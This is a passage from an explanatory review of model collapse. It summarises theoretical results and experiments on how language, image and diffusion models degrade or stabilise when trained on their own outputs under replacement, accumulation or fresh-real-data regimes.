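Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial and doubt that a smooth model could fail this way. They also argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. The examples rule out a general guarantee for accumulation but are weak evidence that actual language models would fail under it.

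### New real data that nobody can identify

A fixed stock of real data can limit the error but cannot remove it. New real data can, even if the developer has no means of telling them from synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a loop that fits a bell curve to an accumulating pool. Each generation adds a batch with a synthetic share s(t), and the learner treats all points in the pool alike. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if the following sum is infinite:

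Σ (1 − s(t)) · (size of batch t) / (size of the pool including batch t)

Each term is the fraction of the pool made up of real data from batch t. If all batches are the same size, the term is roughly (1 − s(t))/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so any constant share of real data in each batch, even 1%, is enough.

The real share can also shrink to zero, if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t) meets the criterion, but a share of 1/√t does not. With 1/√t, the loop still collects an unlimited number of real points over time. Fitting those points alone would recover the true curve, but in the pool they become so diluted that the error levels off above zero.

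Even when the criterion holds, convergence can be extremely slow. With a constant share s of synthetic data, generation t removes a fraction of about (1 − s)/t of the existing error in the mean. The square of an old error therefore shrinks in proportion to t^(−2(1−s)), while new sampling noise averages out in proportion to 1/t. The slower process determines the overall speed, and the two rates are equal at s = 1/2. Synthetic data that make up less than half of each batch increase the error by a constant factor without changing its rate of decline, but above half, old errors dominate. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at s = 0.9, and about 10^15 times as much at s = 0.99.

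The error may also get worse before it improves. For a loop with 20 initial real points and batches of 10, the squared error at s = 0.9 rises by 25% before falling. Detecting synthetic data is valuable in such loops because, after a million samples at a synthetic share of 90–95%, the mean is only as accurate as one calculated from about a thousandth of the real points in the pool. Turgeman and Tirer ran a similar loop with a diffusion model. At a large synthetic share, the model's images stopped improving after some generations, which the bell-curve theory does not predict.

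### What one real data point can do

In June 2026, Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* reported in Tom's Guide that tiny amounts of human data may keep AI from degrading itself. The underlying research was first released as a preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (2025), by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, and appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author, according to Foffano's news article, also titled *Lost in Retraining*. King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), states that a single outside data point can prevent collapse "in all cases".

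The preprint's narrower claim concerns exponential families, not language models. For these models, adding one outside data point in every generation "may" be enough to prevent collapse, depending on the model and the data. Collapse here means that the model gets stuck producing one output or a few kinds of output.

Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run distribution of the model's parameters θ when each generation trains on M synthetic and k real points, with M much larger than k. For maximum likelihood, the probability of finding the loop at θ is proportional to

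exp(−2k · D(θ))

where D(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss on real data from using model θ instead of the true distribution. M does not appear in the formula, so one real point has the same long-run effect among a thousand synthetic points as among a billion.

We can see why from the estimated average. For data with variance σ², each generation adds noise with a variance of about σ²/M, and 1 − s² is about 2k/M. Dividing the first by the second gives the estimated average a long-run variance of about σ²/(2k). More synthetic data weaken the correction but reduce the noise by the same factor.

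With k = 1, the variance is σ²/2, so the estimate is about as accurate as the average of two real data points. One real point per generation therefore prevents collapse but doesn't make the model accurate. The problem is worse for rare outputs. If writers use "a storm in a teacup" 10% of the time, and each generation includes one real example of the choice between that phrase and its alternative, the formula implies that the model uses the phrase less than 1% of the time in about 46% of generations. With 100 real examples per generation, the phrase's frequency usually stays between 6% and 14%. For large M, this accuracy depends on the number of real examples in each generation, not on their share of the data.

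The correction is also slow. One real point among a million removes about a millionth of the error per generation, so it has almost no effect over the few generations a developer might train. Random drift is equally slow at that sample size, so the danger that the press release's remedy is meant to prevent would take around a million generations to develop.

### How the learner can move the fixed point

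Maximum likelihood adds little bias of its own to these loops, but practical training methods may add more. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan find such a bias in how diffusion models generate data. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. The final steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop a short time t₀ before the end, which leaves a little noise in the output.

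Khelifa and colleagues study a fresh-data loop in which training is otherwise perfect and samples are unlimited. Each generation blurs a mixture of real data and the current model's output:

next model = blur[(1 − s) · real data + s · current model]

The loop has exactly one fixed point. In it, a fraction 1 − s of the distribution is real data blurred once, (1 − s)s is real data blurred twice, (1 − s)s² is real data blurred three times, and so on. The average number of blurs is 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at s = 0.5 and 10 at s = 0.9. The same factor multiplies the constant bias c in the estimated average. Each generation reduces the distance to the fixed point by at least a constant factor, so the starting model's influence dies out.

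The blur removes fine detail faster than coarse structure. Suppose the real data form two humps centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and t₀ is set deliberately large at 0.1. The data still show two humps after 21 blurs but only one after 22. About 11% of the final distribution has gone through 22 or more blurs at s = 0.9, compared with less than a millionth at s = 0.5.

In this form of collapse, the data drift away from the real distribution, but their variance need not fall. Each blur shrinks the data slightly towards zero and adds noise. If the data start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, these effects on the variance cancel, so a researcher who tracked only variance would see no change. As the share of real data approaches zero, the fixed point approaches a standard bell curve, whatever the original data looked like. Khelifa and colleagues prove that developers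 can stop the blurs from compounding by reducing t₀ towards zero over successive generations. If training is imperfect, the loop stays within a limited distance of the ideal fixed point.

### What decides where a loop settles

In a loop with a constant share of new real data, the final model depends on the real distribution and any bias that the learner adds. The starting model affects only the early generations, provided it is close enough to the fixed point for the stability result to apply. In an accumulation loop without new real data, the starting model matters most, because later changes are too small to move the loop far. In a replacement loop that counts phrases, which phrase survives is random, and each phrase's odds depend on its starting frequency.

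A loop without real data can also settle on the learner's assumptions. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved this in 2007 for chains of Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it to a posterior after seeing data. In their chains, each learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner, who has the same prior.

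Suppose the hypotheses across many parallel chains already follow the prior distribution. The data they generate then follow the distribution the prior predicts. Updating on these data and drawing new hypotheses from the posterior gives the prior distribution again, so the prior is a fixed point. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chains converge to the prior from any starting point.

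For example, suppose learners consider two hypotheses, that people write "a storm in a teacup" 10% of the time or that they write it 90% of the time. Their prior gives the first a probability of 70%, and each learner sees one example. Even if every chain starts from the 90% hypothesis, 28% hold the 10% hypothesis after one generation, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten. More examples per learner would slow this change but not alter the outcome. Each chain keeps switching between the hypotheses and spends about 70% of its time on the first.

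The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Jangjoo and colleagues analyse learners who always take the most probable parameters instead of drawing them at random. With no real data, the long-run distribution, if one exists, is proportional to the square of the prior, so the loop concentrates more strongly on the parameters the prior favours. In their Poisson example, however, a loop with an exponential prior still collapses to zero unless real data enter.

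Neural networks have no explicit prior, but their design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others. Gilestro's sequence networks behaved as if each generation mutated slightly towards a fixed prior. Researchers could test for this in a larger model by starting several replacement loops from different datasets. If the loops end with similar output distributions, the learner determines the outcome, but if the differences between the datasets persist, the starting data still matter.

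## Language-model experiments that replace the data each generation

The mathematical results cover simple models such as frequency tables and bell curves. Researchers have run loops of three to fifty generations to test whether neural language models lose quality and variety in the same way. In most of these loops the models get worse, but much of the decline in the best-known experiment probably comes from the method used to select each word when generating text.

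### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on the Wikipedia articles in Wikitext-2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations made up a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained on it. The loop ran for nine generations after the first model, and the researchers repeated it five times with different random seeds.

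The models generated text by beam search with a width of five. At each step, the program extends its partial continuations and keeps the five most probable. At the end, it returns the most probable text it has found.

Training on real data lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. In the loops without real data, perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points, to at most 62. This was still far below 115, so the later models kept part of what the first model had learned.

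In a second version, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Perplexity stayed roughly between 32 and 42, which Shumailov and colleagues call minor degradation. However, they trained these models for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

### More typical text and a new tail of errors

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, trained on real articles, to score what later models wrote. Over the generations, more and more outputs had low perplexity, meaning they were among the texts the first model was most likely to produce. A long tail of outputs with very high perplexity also appeared, which the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a passage on revival architecture, and generation 9 with a list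 of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The pile-up resembles the loss of rare outcomes in the counting loop. The counting loop produces nothing like the new tail, because only a model that generalises can produce text absent from its training data.

Many of the later outputs repeated phrases. To test whether repetition caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 2.0. The models then produced less probable continuations, and the models trained on that text did even worse, with perplexity doubling. The decline can therefore happen without repeated phrases. The test does not rule out beam search as a cause, because the penalised models still searched for the highest-scoring text.

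### Correct answers that become identical

Perplexity combines accuracy and variety in one number. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf measured them separately in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) by training models on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)". A computer can check whether such an expression is well formed and whether it evaluates to True, as all 10,000 expressions in the original dataset did. The researchers trained each 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch and ran the main replacement loop once, for 50 generations.

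In Briesch and colleagues' experiment, the share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first model's output, then climbed to 100% by the sixth model. Meanwhile, variety fell steeply. They measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to their length. This measure reached zero with the 39th model, which wrote the same expression every time. Counting distinct expressions would have revealed the problem late, because their number held steady for about ten generations before dropping to around 400 by the 15th model and to fewer than ten by the 21st.

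Each loop strengthened whichever kind of expression, true or false, was in the majority, so the rise in correctness does not show that the models got better at logic. When Briesch and colleagues started a loop with only false expressions, the share of false ones also dipped by about 20% and then rose to 100%.

The sampling temperature of 0.8 could explain this. It raises the odds between two options to the power of 1.25. If it acted directly on the choice between true and false expressions, an 80% share in the first model's output would grow to about 99% by the sixth. This is only a rough check, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

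Loops that also trained on data besides the latest generation's output lost variety more slowly. Over 50 generations, variety fell by 30% when the original data and each generation's output had equal shares of a fixed-size dataset, and by 22% when the dataset grew by one new real expression for every nine synthetic ones. Briesch and colleagues expect these loops to reach zero variety eventually, but 50 generations are too few to establish that, and in theory the decline can level off in loops with fresh data.

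### Words, sentence structure and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured three kinds of variety in ordinary English. They used OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125M, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. For each task they trained six models in a row, the first on human text and each later one on the previous model's output.

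The lexical measures include the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. The syntactic measure compares diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another, and the semantic measure compares numerical representations of sentence meaning.

| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Syntactic variety | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
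| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

*Scores for human text, the first model and the sixth model, from Guo and colleagues. Higher means more varied.*

Much of the lexical loss happened before any model trained on synthetic text. In the stories, distinct three-word sequences fell by 26 points between the human text and the first model's output, and by only 6 points over the next five models. But repeated training on synthetic text accounts for most of the loss of syntactic variety in the stories.

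Guo and colleagues conclude that variety falls fastest in the most creative task. Their results show this for syntax, but distinct three-word sequences fell by only 13% from the first story model to the sixth, compared with 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. They also chose different sampling settings to suit each task, with temperatures of 0.3 for news, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories. As they argue, a decline under all three settings supports a general conclusion, but the differences between the settings make it hard to say which task is most vulnerable.

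Semantic variety barely changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that synthetic data affect the form of a text more than its content. Another possible reason is that every model received the same human-written articles, titles and story prompts, which would keep the subjects varied even if the writing became uniform.

### How much comes from the decoding method

Beam search is a doubtful choice for an experiment on ordinary text generation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that it produces generic, repetitive text even from GPT-2 Large, without any training on generated text. Developers have largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). It also normally involves no randomness, so it always rejects a continuation with a probability of 1% in favor of a likelier one, however large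 the dataset. This adds a consistent bias toward likely text, whereas the counting loop drifts at random. Shumailov and colleagues' closest answer to this objection is the repetition test.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar loop on Wikitext-2 with six decoding methods and two models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In generation 0, perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2, regardless of decoding method.

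| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 variety | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 3.0 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Nucleus (likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability) | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| Top-k (50 likeliest tokens) | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
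| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |

*Results in generation 9, from Drayson and colleagues. Variety is a score based on repeated word sequences within a text; human text scores 88.8.*

Switching from beam search to pure sampling removes about 95% of the rise in test loss for SmolLM2 and only about 30% for GPT-2. Beam search can therefore cause most of the decline in a training loop, but a weaker model such as GPT-2 still declines substantially without it.

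The decoding method also affects how the outputs get worse. In GPT-2 loops that kept some human data, top-k sampling moved outputs towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, while pure sampling moved them towards unlikely and often incoherent text. Shumailov and colleagues saw both changes together. Variety scores do not detect the shift towards incoherent text. Under pure sampling, GPT-2's variety score ended above that of human text, even though a separate measure of similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

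### Repeated passes and repeated random numbers

Training settings can cause further decline. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became overconfident. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

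The average entropy of the model's next-token choices, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. Sumit and colleagues traced this to two settings. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that answer. It also used nucleus sampling, which always picks a token if its probability is at least 95%. When they trained on each answer once and sampled without excluding unlikely tokens, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth.

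This agrees with the fixed-point argument that training a model on exact samples of its own output should not, on average, change it. Sumit and colleagues ran this version only once, but the result suggests that replacement alone does not necessarily make a model more confident. Shumailov and colleagues trained for five epochs per generation, so repeated passes over the same data may also have contributed to their result.

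In *ForTIFAI* (2025, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues tried to counter overconfidence by changing the training method. In their loop, the newest model rewrites the whole previous dataset, and the researchers add a fixed batch of new human text. Over six stages, the human share falls from 100% to about 15%. Their method ignores tokens the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. Llama and Gemma models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance broke down. When Sumit and colleagues tried the same method, it prevented most of the overconfidence but slowed the fall in entropy only slightly.

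The way random seeds are set can make collapse much faster. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied loops that generate text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a researcher gives vLLM one random seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same sequence of random draws. These draws favour certain words at the same position in many unrelated texts. Training on the texts makes those words more likely, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws favour them again.

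The share of distinct four-word sequences written by StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when each generation reused the same seed. The share ended at 0.95 when each generation used a new seed for all prompts, and it stayed above 0.99 when every prompt had its own seed. Across seven models from five families, reusing the seed lowered the share to between 0.045 and 0.38.

Liu and Han found signs of the problem in a published experiment with Gemma-2-27B. Texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times made up three quarters of one released training set. They did not establish how much this affected the experiment's conclusions. The problem cannot explain the OPT-125m result if the beam search there used no random draws, as is normal.

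Liu and Han's loops with separate seeds come closest to isolating the effect of replacement in models of this size, although they still used nucleus sampling and repetition penalties. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, with the perplexity of their output, as scored by GPT-2 Large, rising by roughly 33% to 100% in three generations. The other three became incoherent, and one of them ended up writing mostly brackets and punctuation. Liu and Han did not test whether a different training recipe would have prevented this.

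### The fine-tuning objection

All of these models except Briesch and colleagues' had already been trained on large collections of text before the loop began. Developers of major models usually train them from scratch, so experiments that fine-tune a small model on one dataset may be a poor guide to what happens to those models.

Shumailov and colleagues reply that fine-tuning is the most common way to train a language model because training from scratch is expensive. They also argue that fine-tuning should make collapse less likely, since it keeps a model close to its starting point. They say they could easily replicate the results with larger models outside fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

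The argument about starting points is reasonable, because Guo and colleagues, Drayson and colleagues, and Liu and Han all return to the original pretrained model in each generation, which restores everything it learned before the loop. Their prompts also come from human text, and only the synthetic continuations pass from one model to the next, so these loops are only partial replacements. Briesch and colleagues' loop had neither safeguard, and it was the one that ended in a single repeated output.

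That loop also shows that the loss of variety doesn't depend on fine-tuning, but its models were tiny and their language had only eight tokens. Briesch and colleagues defend the artificial language on the grounds that natural text can't be graded as exactly. They expect larger models to lose variety too, though perhaps differently. Drayson and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that larger models may collapse more severely. In their own experiment, the larger model degraded far less than the smaller one under pure sampling but far more under beam search. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't show how size affects collapse.

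### How the human data affect the decline

The starting data also matter. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared loops on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs over 20 generations. At each generation, they fine-tuned one of four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The training pool kept older posts and usually gained new human ones, so these were not pure replacement loops.

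To find out which properties of the data mattered, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters and ran two loops on each, with synthetic posts making up an eighth or a quarter of each new batch. They then compared the quality and semantic variety of the last generation's output with those of the first.

Quality fell more when the human posts were longer or had more varied wording, and less when they were better written or covered more varied meanings. If the regression uses standardised measures, as its coefficients suggest, a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of wording was associated with a further loss of about 6% of the initial quality score. The same increase in the quality of the human posts was associated with a loss about 6% smaller.

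These are correlations. When the researchers varied the quality of the human data directly, higher-quality tweets led to less deterioration, but quality made no strong difference for Reddit posts. In loops that mixed all three kinds of text, each kind changed almost independently, and only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects were of one kind on another. A model could therefore get worse at writing tweets while its encyclopedia paragraphs stayed much the same.

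### Which changes have a consistent direction

Perplexity on real text rose in all five OPT-125m runs, and in both of Drayson and colleagues' models under all six decoding methods. This shows that the models consistently became worse at predicting human text, but not that they all changed in the same way. In Drayson and colleagues' models, variety usually fell when decoding favoured likely tokens, but it rose slightly in both under pure sampling.

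Separate runs can also end differently. Briesch and colleagues ran five loops of ten generations from an equal mixture of true and false expressions. One loop quickly shifted to only true expressions and another to only false ones, a third moved slowly towards true, and two stayed balanced. A temperature below 1 reinforces whichever type is more common, but chance can decide which type that is. By the same rough calculation as before, sampling noise would typically move the share of true expressions only about six percentage points from an even split in ten generations, so the fast runs probably also reflect differences in training.

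In Liu and Han's loops, the random draws determined which phrase became dominant. One chain that reused a seed converged on a string of capitalised words that appeared in none of the prompts. A shared seed pushes models with the same vocabulary toward the same words at the same positions, so two different models may arrive at the same phrase without sharing a preference for it.

Political content gives better evidence of a consistent direction. Kovač and colleagues ran loops on tweets by US senators, with different mixes of left-wing and right-wing posts, and used a Llama model to score the results. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing datasets both led to more moderate tweets. Moderately left-wing data led to tweets further to the left, and moderately right-wing data led to tweets slightly left of centre. A pull towards a single point slightly left of centre would explain all of these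 results. This would be a directed bias, strong enough to show even though each loop kept receiving human tweets with its original political mix.

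## Experiments that compare replacing, keeping and adding real data

Experiments that only replace real data cannot show how much damage would remain if developers kept it. Several research groups have therefore tested the same model with real data replaced, kept or added. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed stock of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that accumulating data across generations avoids model collapse. These conclusions conflict mostly because the groups define and measure collapse differently. The rest of the conflict depends on whether each generation's errors are random or always in the same direction.

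### Image models under three regimes

Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained every model from scratch, so only images passed from one generation to the next.

Under replacement, each later model trained on as many synthetic images as the first model had real ones. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew more prominent up to the ninth model, the last one shown. The researchers suggest the pattern may be a fingerprint of the network's design. If so, it is a directed bias, and larger samples would not remove it. FID rose for both faces and digits, while precision and recall fell. The digits began as ten clusters, one for each numeral. These clusters drifted away from the real ones and eventually merged, even though the model received the intended numeral as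 an input.

With a sampling bias of b = 0.7 for faces and b = 0.5 for digits, precision rose but recall fell faster than without bias. FID still got worse because it also depends on variety. In one biased loop, the model ended up generating roughly one version of each digit, and recall fell to zero. Without sampling bias, an older type of image generator steadily lost both precision and recall over 100 generations on the digits.

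In another set of loops, every generation also trained on the full original dataset. For the faces, the researchers kept all earlier synthetic images too, making this loop an example of accumulation. For the digits, they first kept only the newest model's 60,000 images, then repeated the experiment keeping all the earlier ones as well. The scores moved in the same direction as under replacement, but more slowly, and keeping the older synthetic digits slowed the decline further. The cross-hatching still appeared on the faces, though less prominently.

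In the fresh-data loop, each generation of the digit model after the first trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 from the previous model. This time, FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real images. A simulation with a 100-dimensional bell curve tested this more severely. The first model had either 100 or 1,000 real points, and each later generation received 100 new real points and 900 synthetic ones. The distance from the true distribution again settled at a level that did not depend on the first model, consistent with the fixed-point theory.

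The digit experiments do not show how much better new real data are than old, because the fresh-data loop used 4,000 images per generation and the fixed-data loop used at least 120,000. A collection of 60,000 digits can supply only 30 separate batches of 2,000, so a fresh-data loop must either use small batches or run for few generations.

### Language models that keep earlier stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. They used TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. The stories count as real data only in the sense that no model in the loop produced them. In each generation, a new model trained for one pass over the dataset and then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

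| Model | First model | Fourth model, replacement | Fourth model, larger synthetic dataset | Fourth model, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | not run | 1.75 |
| GPT-2, 9M, one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 2.28 |
| The same, three passes | 1.99 | 2.62 | not run | 1.87 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 2.72 | not run | 1.94 |
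| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 2.52 | not run | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 2.23 | not run | 1.59 |

*Loss on held-out TinyStories text, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Lower is better. The sampling temperature is 1 unless stated.*

Under replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth model, so perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. The eighth model in the series trained with the largest Llama wrote invented words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly in every configuration. Changing how long the first model trained did not significantly change the pattern.

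To control for the growing amount of data, the researchers also ran a loop in which the dataset grew just as fast but came entirely from the newest model. For GPT-2 on the full dataset, the gap between replacement and accumulation is 0.65 at the fourth model. The larger synthetic dataset reduces this gap by 0.21. About a third of the benefit therefore comes from the amount of data, and the rest from keeping the real and older synthetic stories. The runs on a fifth of the stories give almost the same split.

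The lower loss under accumulation doesn't show that synthetic stories improve a model as much as real ones would. The fourth model trains for four times as many steps as the first, and these models had not finished learning from the real stories. Repeating the real data was a better use of computing power than adding synthetic data. With a fifth of the stories, one pass through the real data gave a loss of 2.56 and three passes gave 1.99. One pass through the same real stories plus three synthetic datasets took more steps than the three passes but only reached 2.28.

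Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Collapse or Thrive?* by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on about 12,500 examples of answers to instructions. Loss rose over ten generations under replacement but not under accumulation. In a separate experiment, they trained the smallest model for one round on real and synthetic examples mixed in different amounts. A modest number of synthetic examples helped when real ones were scarce. But when real examples were plentiful, some models trained only on real examples did better than models trained on ten times as many real examples plus synthetic ones. Accumulation can therefore prevent a continuing decline over generations and still leave a model worse than it would have been without the synthetic data.

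### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting with 40,000 real shapes and running the loop for eight generations. Test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it rose sharply in the first model trained on synthetic molecules and then hardly changed. Compounding sampling noise should add a similar amount of error in every generation, so a single jump suggests another cause, such as a flaw in how the model generates molecules.

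The third type of model was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. To generate a new picture, it draws the numbers at random. The researchers trained autoencoders on photographs of celebrities and produced 163,000 new faces in each generation. When these faces replaced the earlier training data, the models ended up producing essentially one face.

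In this case, test error kept rising even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. The same model accurately reconstructed real photographs of people with glasses or hats, so it could still represent rare features that it almost never generated. The researchers suggest that these details had come to occupy a smaller part of the space from which the model draws its random numbers.

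Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and co-authors in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. This seemed to happen only when each generation added synthetic data equal to twice the size of the existing dataset. At that rate, the real share of the data falls by two-thirds each generation and is below half a percent after five. The real share can therefore shrink at very different speeds in loops that are all described as accumulating data.

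### Random errors and repeated biases

Two simple models that Kazdan and colleagues analysed suggest why accumulation works in some cases and not in others. One is the bell-curve loop. Under accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the dataset than the last, and generation t multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(Mt²)

where M is the number of points in each batch. These factors approach 1 so quickly that, unlike under replacement, the variance never vanishes. It settles, on average, at 98.4% of its original value for M = 100 and at 84% for M = 10.

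The other model is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve of width h on every data point and adds the curves together. Drawing a sample from it amounts to picking a data point at random and adding noise with variance h². Every generation therefore blurs the data in the same way, however many points it has. Under replacement, 100 generations add 100h² to the variance. Under accumulation, they add

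h² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)

or about 5.2h². This sum has no upper limit, so Kazdan and colleagues find that test loss eventually diverges even under accumulation, although very slowly. The loss can fall at first, because a little blur fills the gaps between data points. Making h smaller as the dataset grows, as statisticians normally do, keeps the total blur finite.

The same reasoning applies to any constant bias c that each generation adds to an estimate.

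| Regime | Error after 10 models | Error after 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10c | 100c |
| Accumulation | 2.9c | 5.2c |
| Half original real data, half from the newest model | 2.0c | 2.0c |

*Error from a constant bias c in each generation, without sampling noise.*

Random errors partly cancel, but consistent biases do not. A constant share of real data limits such a bias better in the long run than an archive in which the real share keeps shrinking. A consistent bias could explain why the autoencoders' error rose slowly, if each autoencoder removes a little fine detail from its pictures. It could also explain why cross-hatching kept appearing on the faces when Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the data. Neither group measured the bias per generation, so this explanation is untested.

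### Loops with a fixed amount of training

Under full accumulation, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues doubt that developers can keep expanding their computing budgets at this rate, so they tested a setup in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. By the tenth model, only about a tenth of the sample is real.

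The paper tests this regime with bell curves, kernel density estimates, linear regression, Gemma 2 fine-tuning and language models trained from scratch on TinyStories. In all five settings, the loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. The abstract describes a gradual degradation and the main text says that losses typically level off, which are both consistent with a loss that rises and then flattens.

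The loop that estimates a single average shows why the error can level off even though the share of real data in each sample approaches zero. Each model makes a sampling error because it is fitted to only part of the archive. Its outputs carry that error into the archive, but they make up a shrinking fraction of the data there. If all the errors are random, the squared error under a fixed budget levels off at about 2.9 times that of a single fit to real data, compared with about 1.6 times under full accumulation.

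Bertrand and colleagues also held the amount of training constant, but they discarded older synthetic images. They used 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and 70,000 images of faces at 64 by 64 pixels. They started each loop with a well-trained model and retrained it 20 times, each time from the previous checkpoint. Each round used as many images as 20 passes through the real dataset. When half of the data were real (a synthetic-to-real ratio r of 1), each real image therefore appeared about 10 times per round instead of 20.

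Without real images, FID diverged for every model. With half real images, it remained stable for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, but the same type of model was stable on faces only when r was below about 0.5. Sample faces from the loop with half real data still looked about as good as those from a model retrained only on real photographs, so looking at a few samples can miss a change that FID detects.

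The diffusion models' recall rose and their precision fell over the rounds of retraining, at every ratio the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, a flow-based generator, which gradually transforms random noise into images, showed falling recall and rising precision. Real data in the loop can therefore prevent runaway decline, but the model still changes, in a direction that depends on the type of model.

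Bertrand and colleagues explicitly disagree with the claim that a loop needs new real data. In their theory, a loop can stay stable without it if the first model is good enough and the share of original data is large enough. Their experiments support this for 20 rounds of fine-tuning, in which each model inherits what earlier ones learned. Alemohammad and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which removes that source of stability.

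### Whether accumulation delays collapse or avoids it

Alemohammad and colleagues call a loop "MAD" if the expected distance between its models and the real distribution grows with each generation. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve "model collapse" for error that grows without limit. A loop can be MAD without collapsing in this sense. In linear regression with accumulated data, for example, each model is on average slightly worse than the one before, but the expected error stays below a fixed limit.

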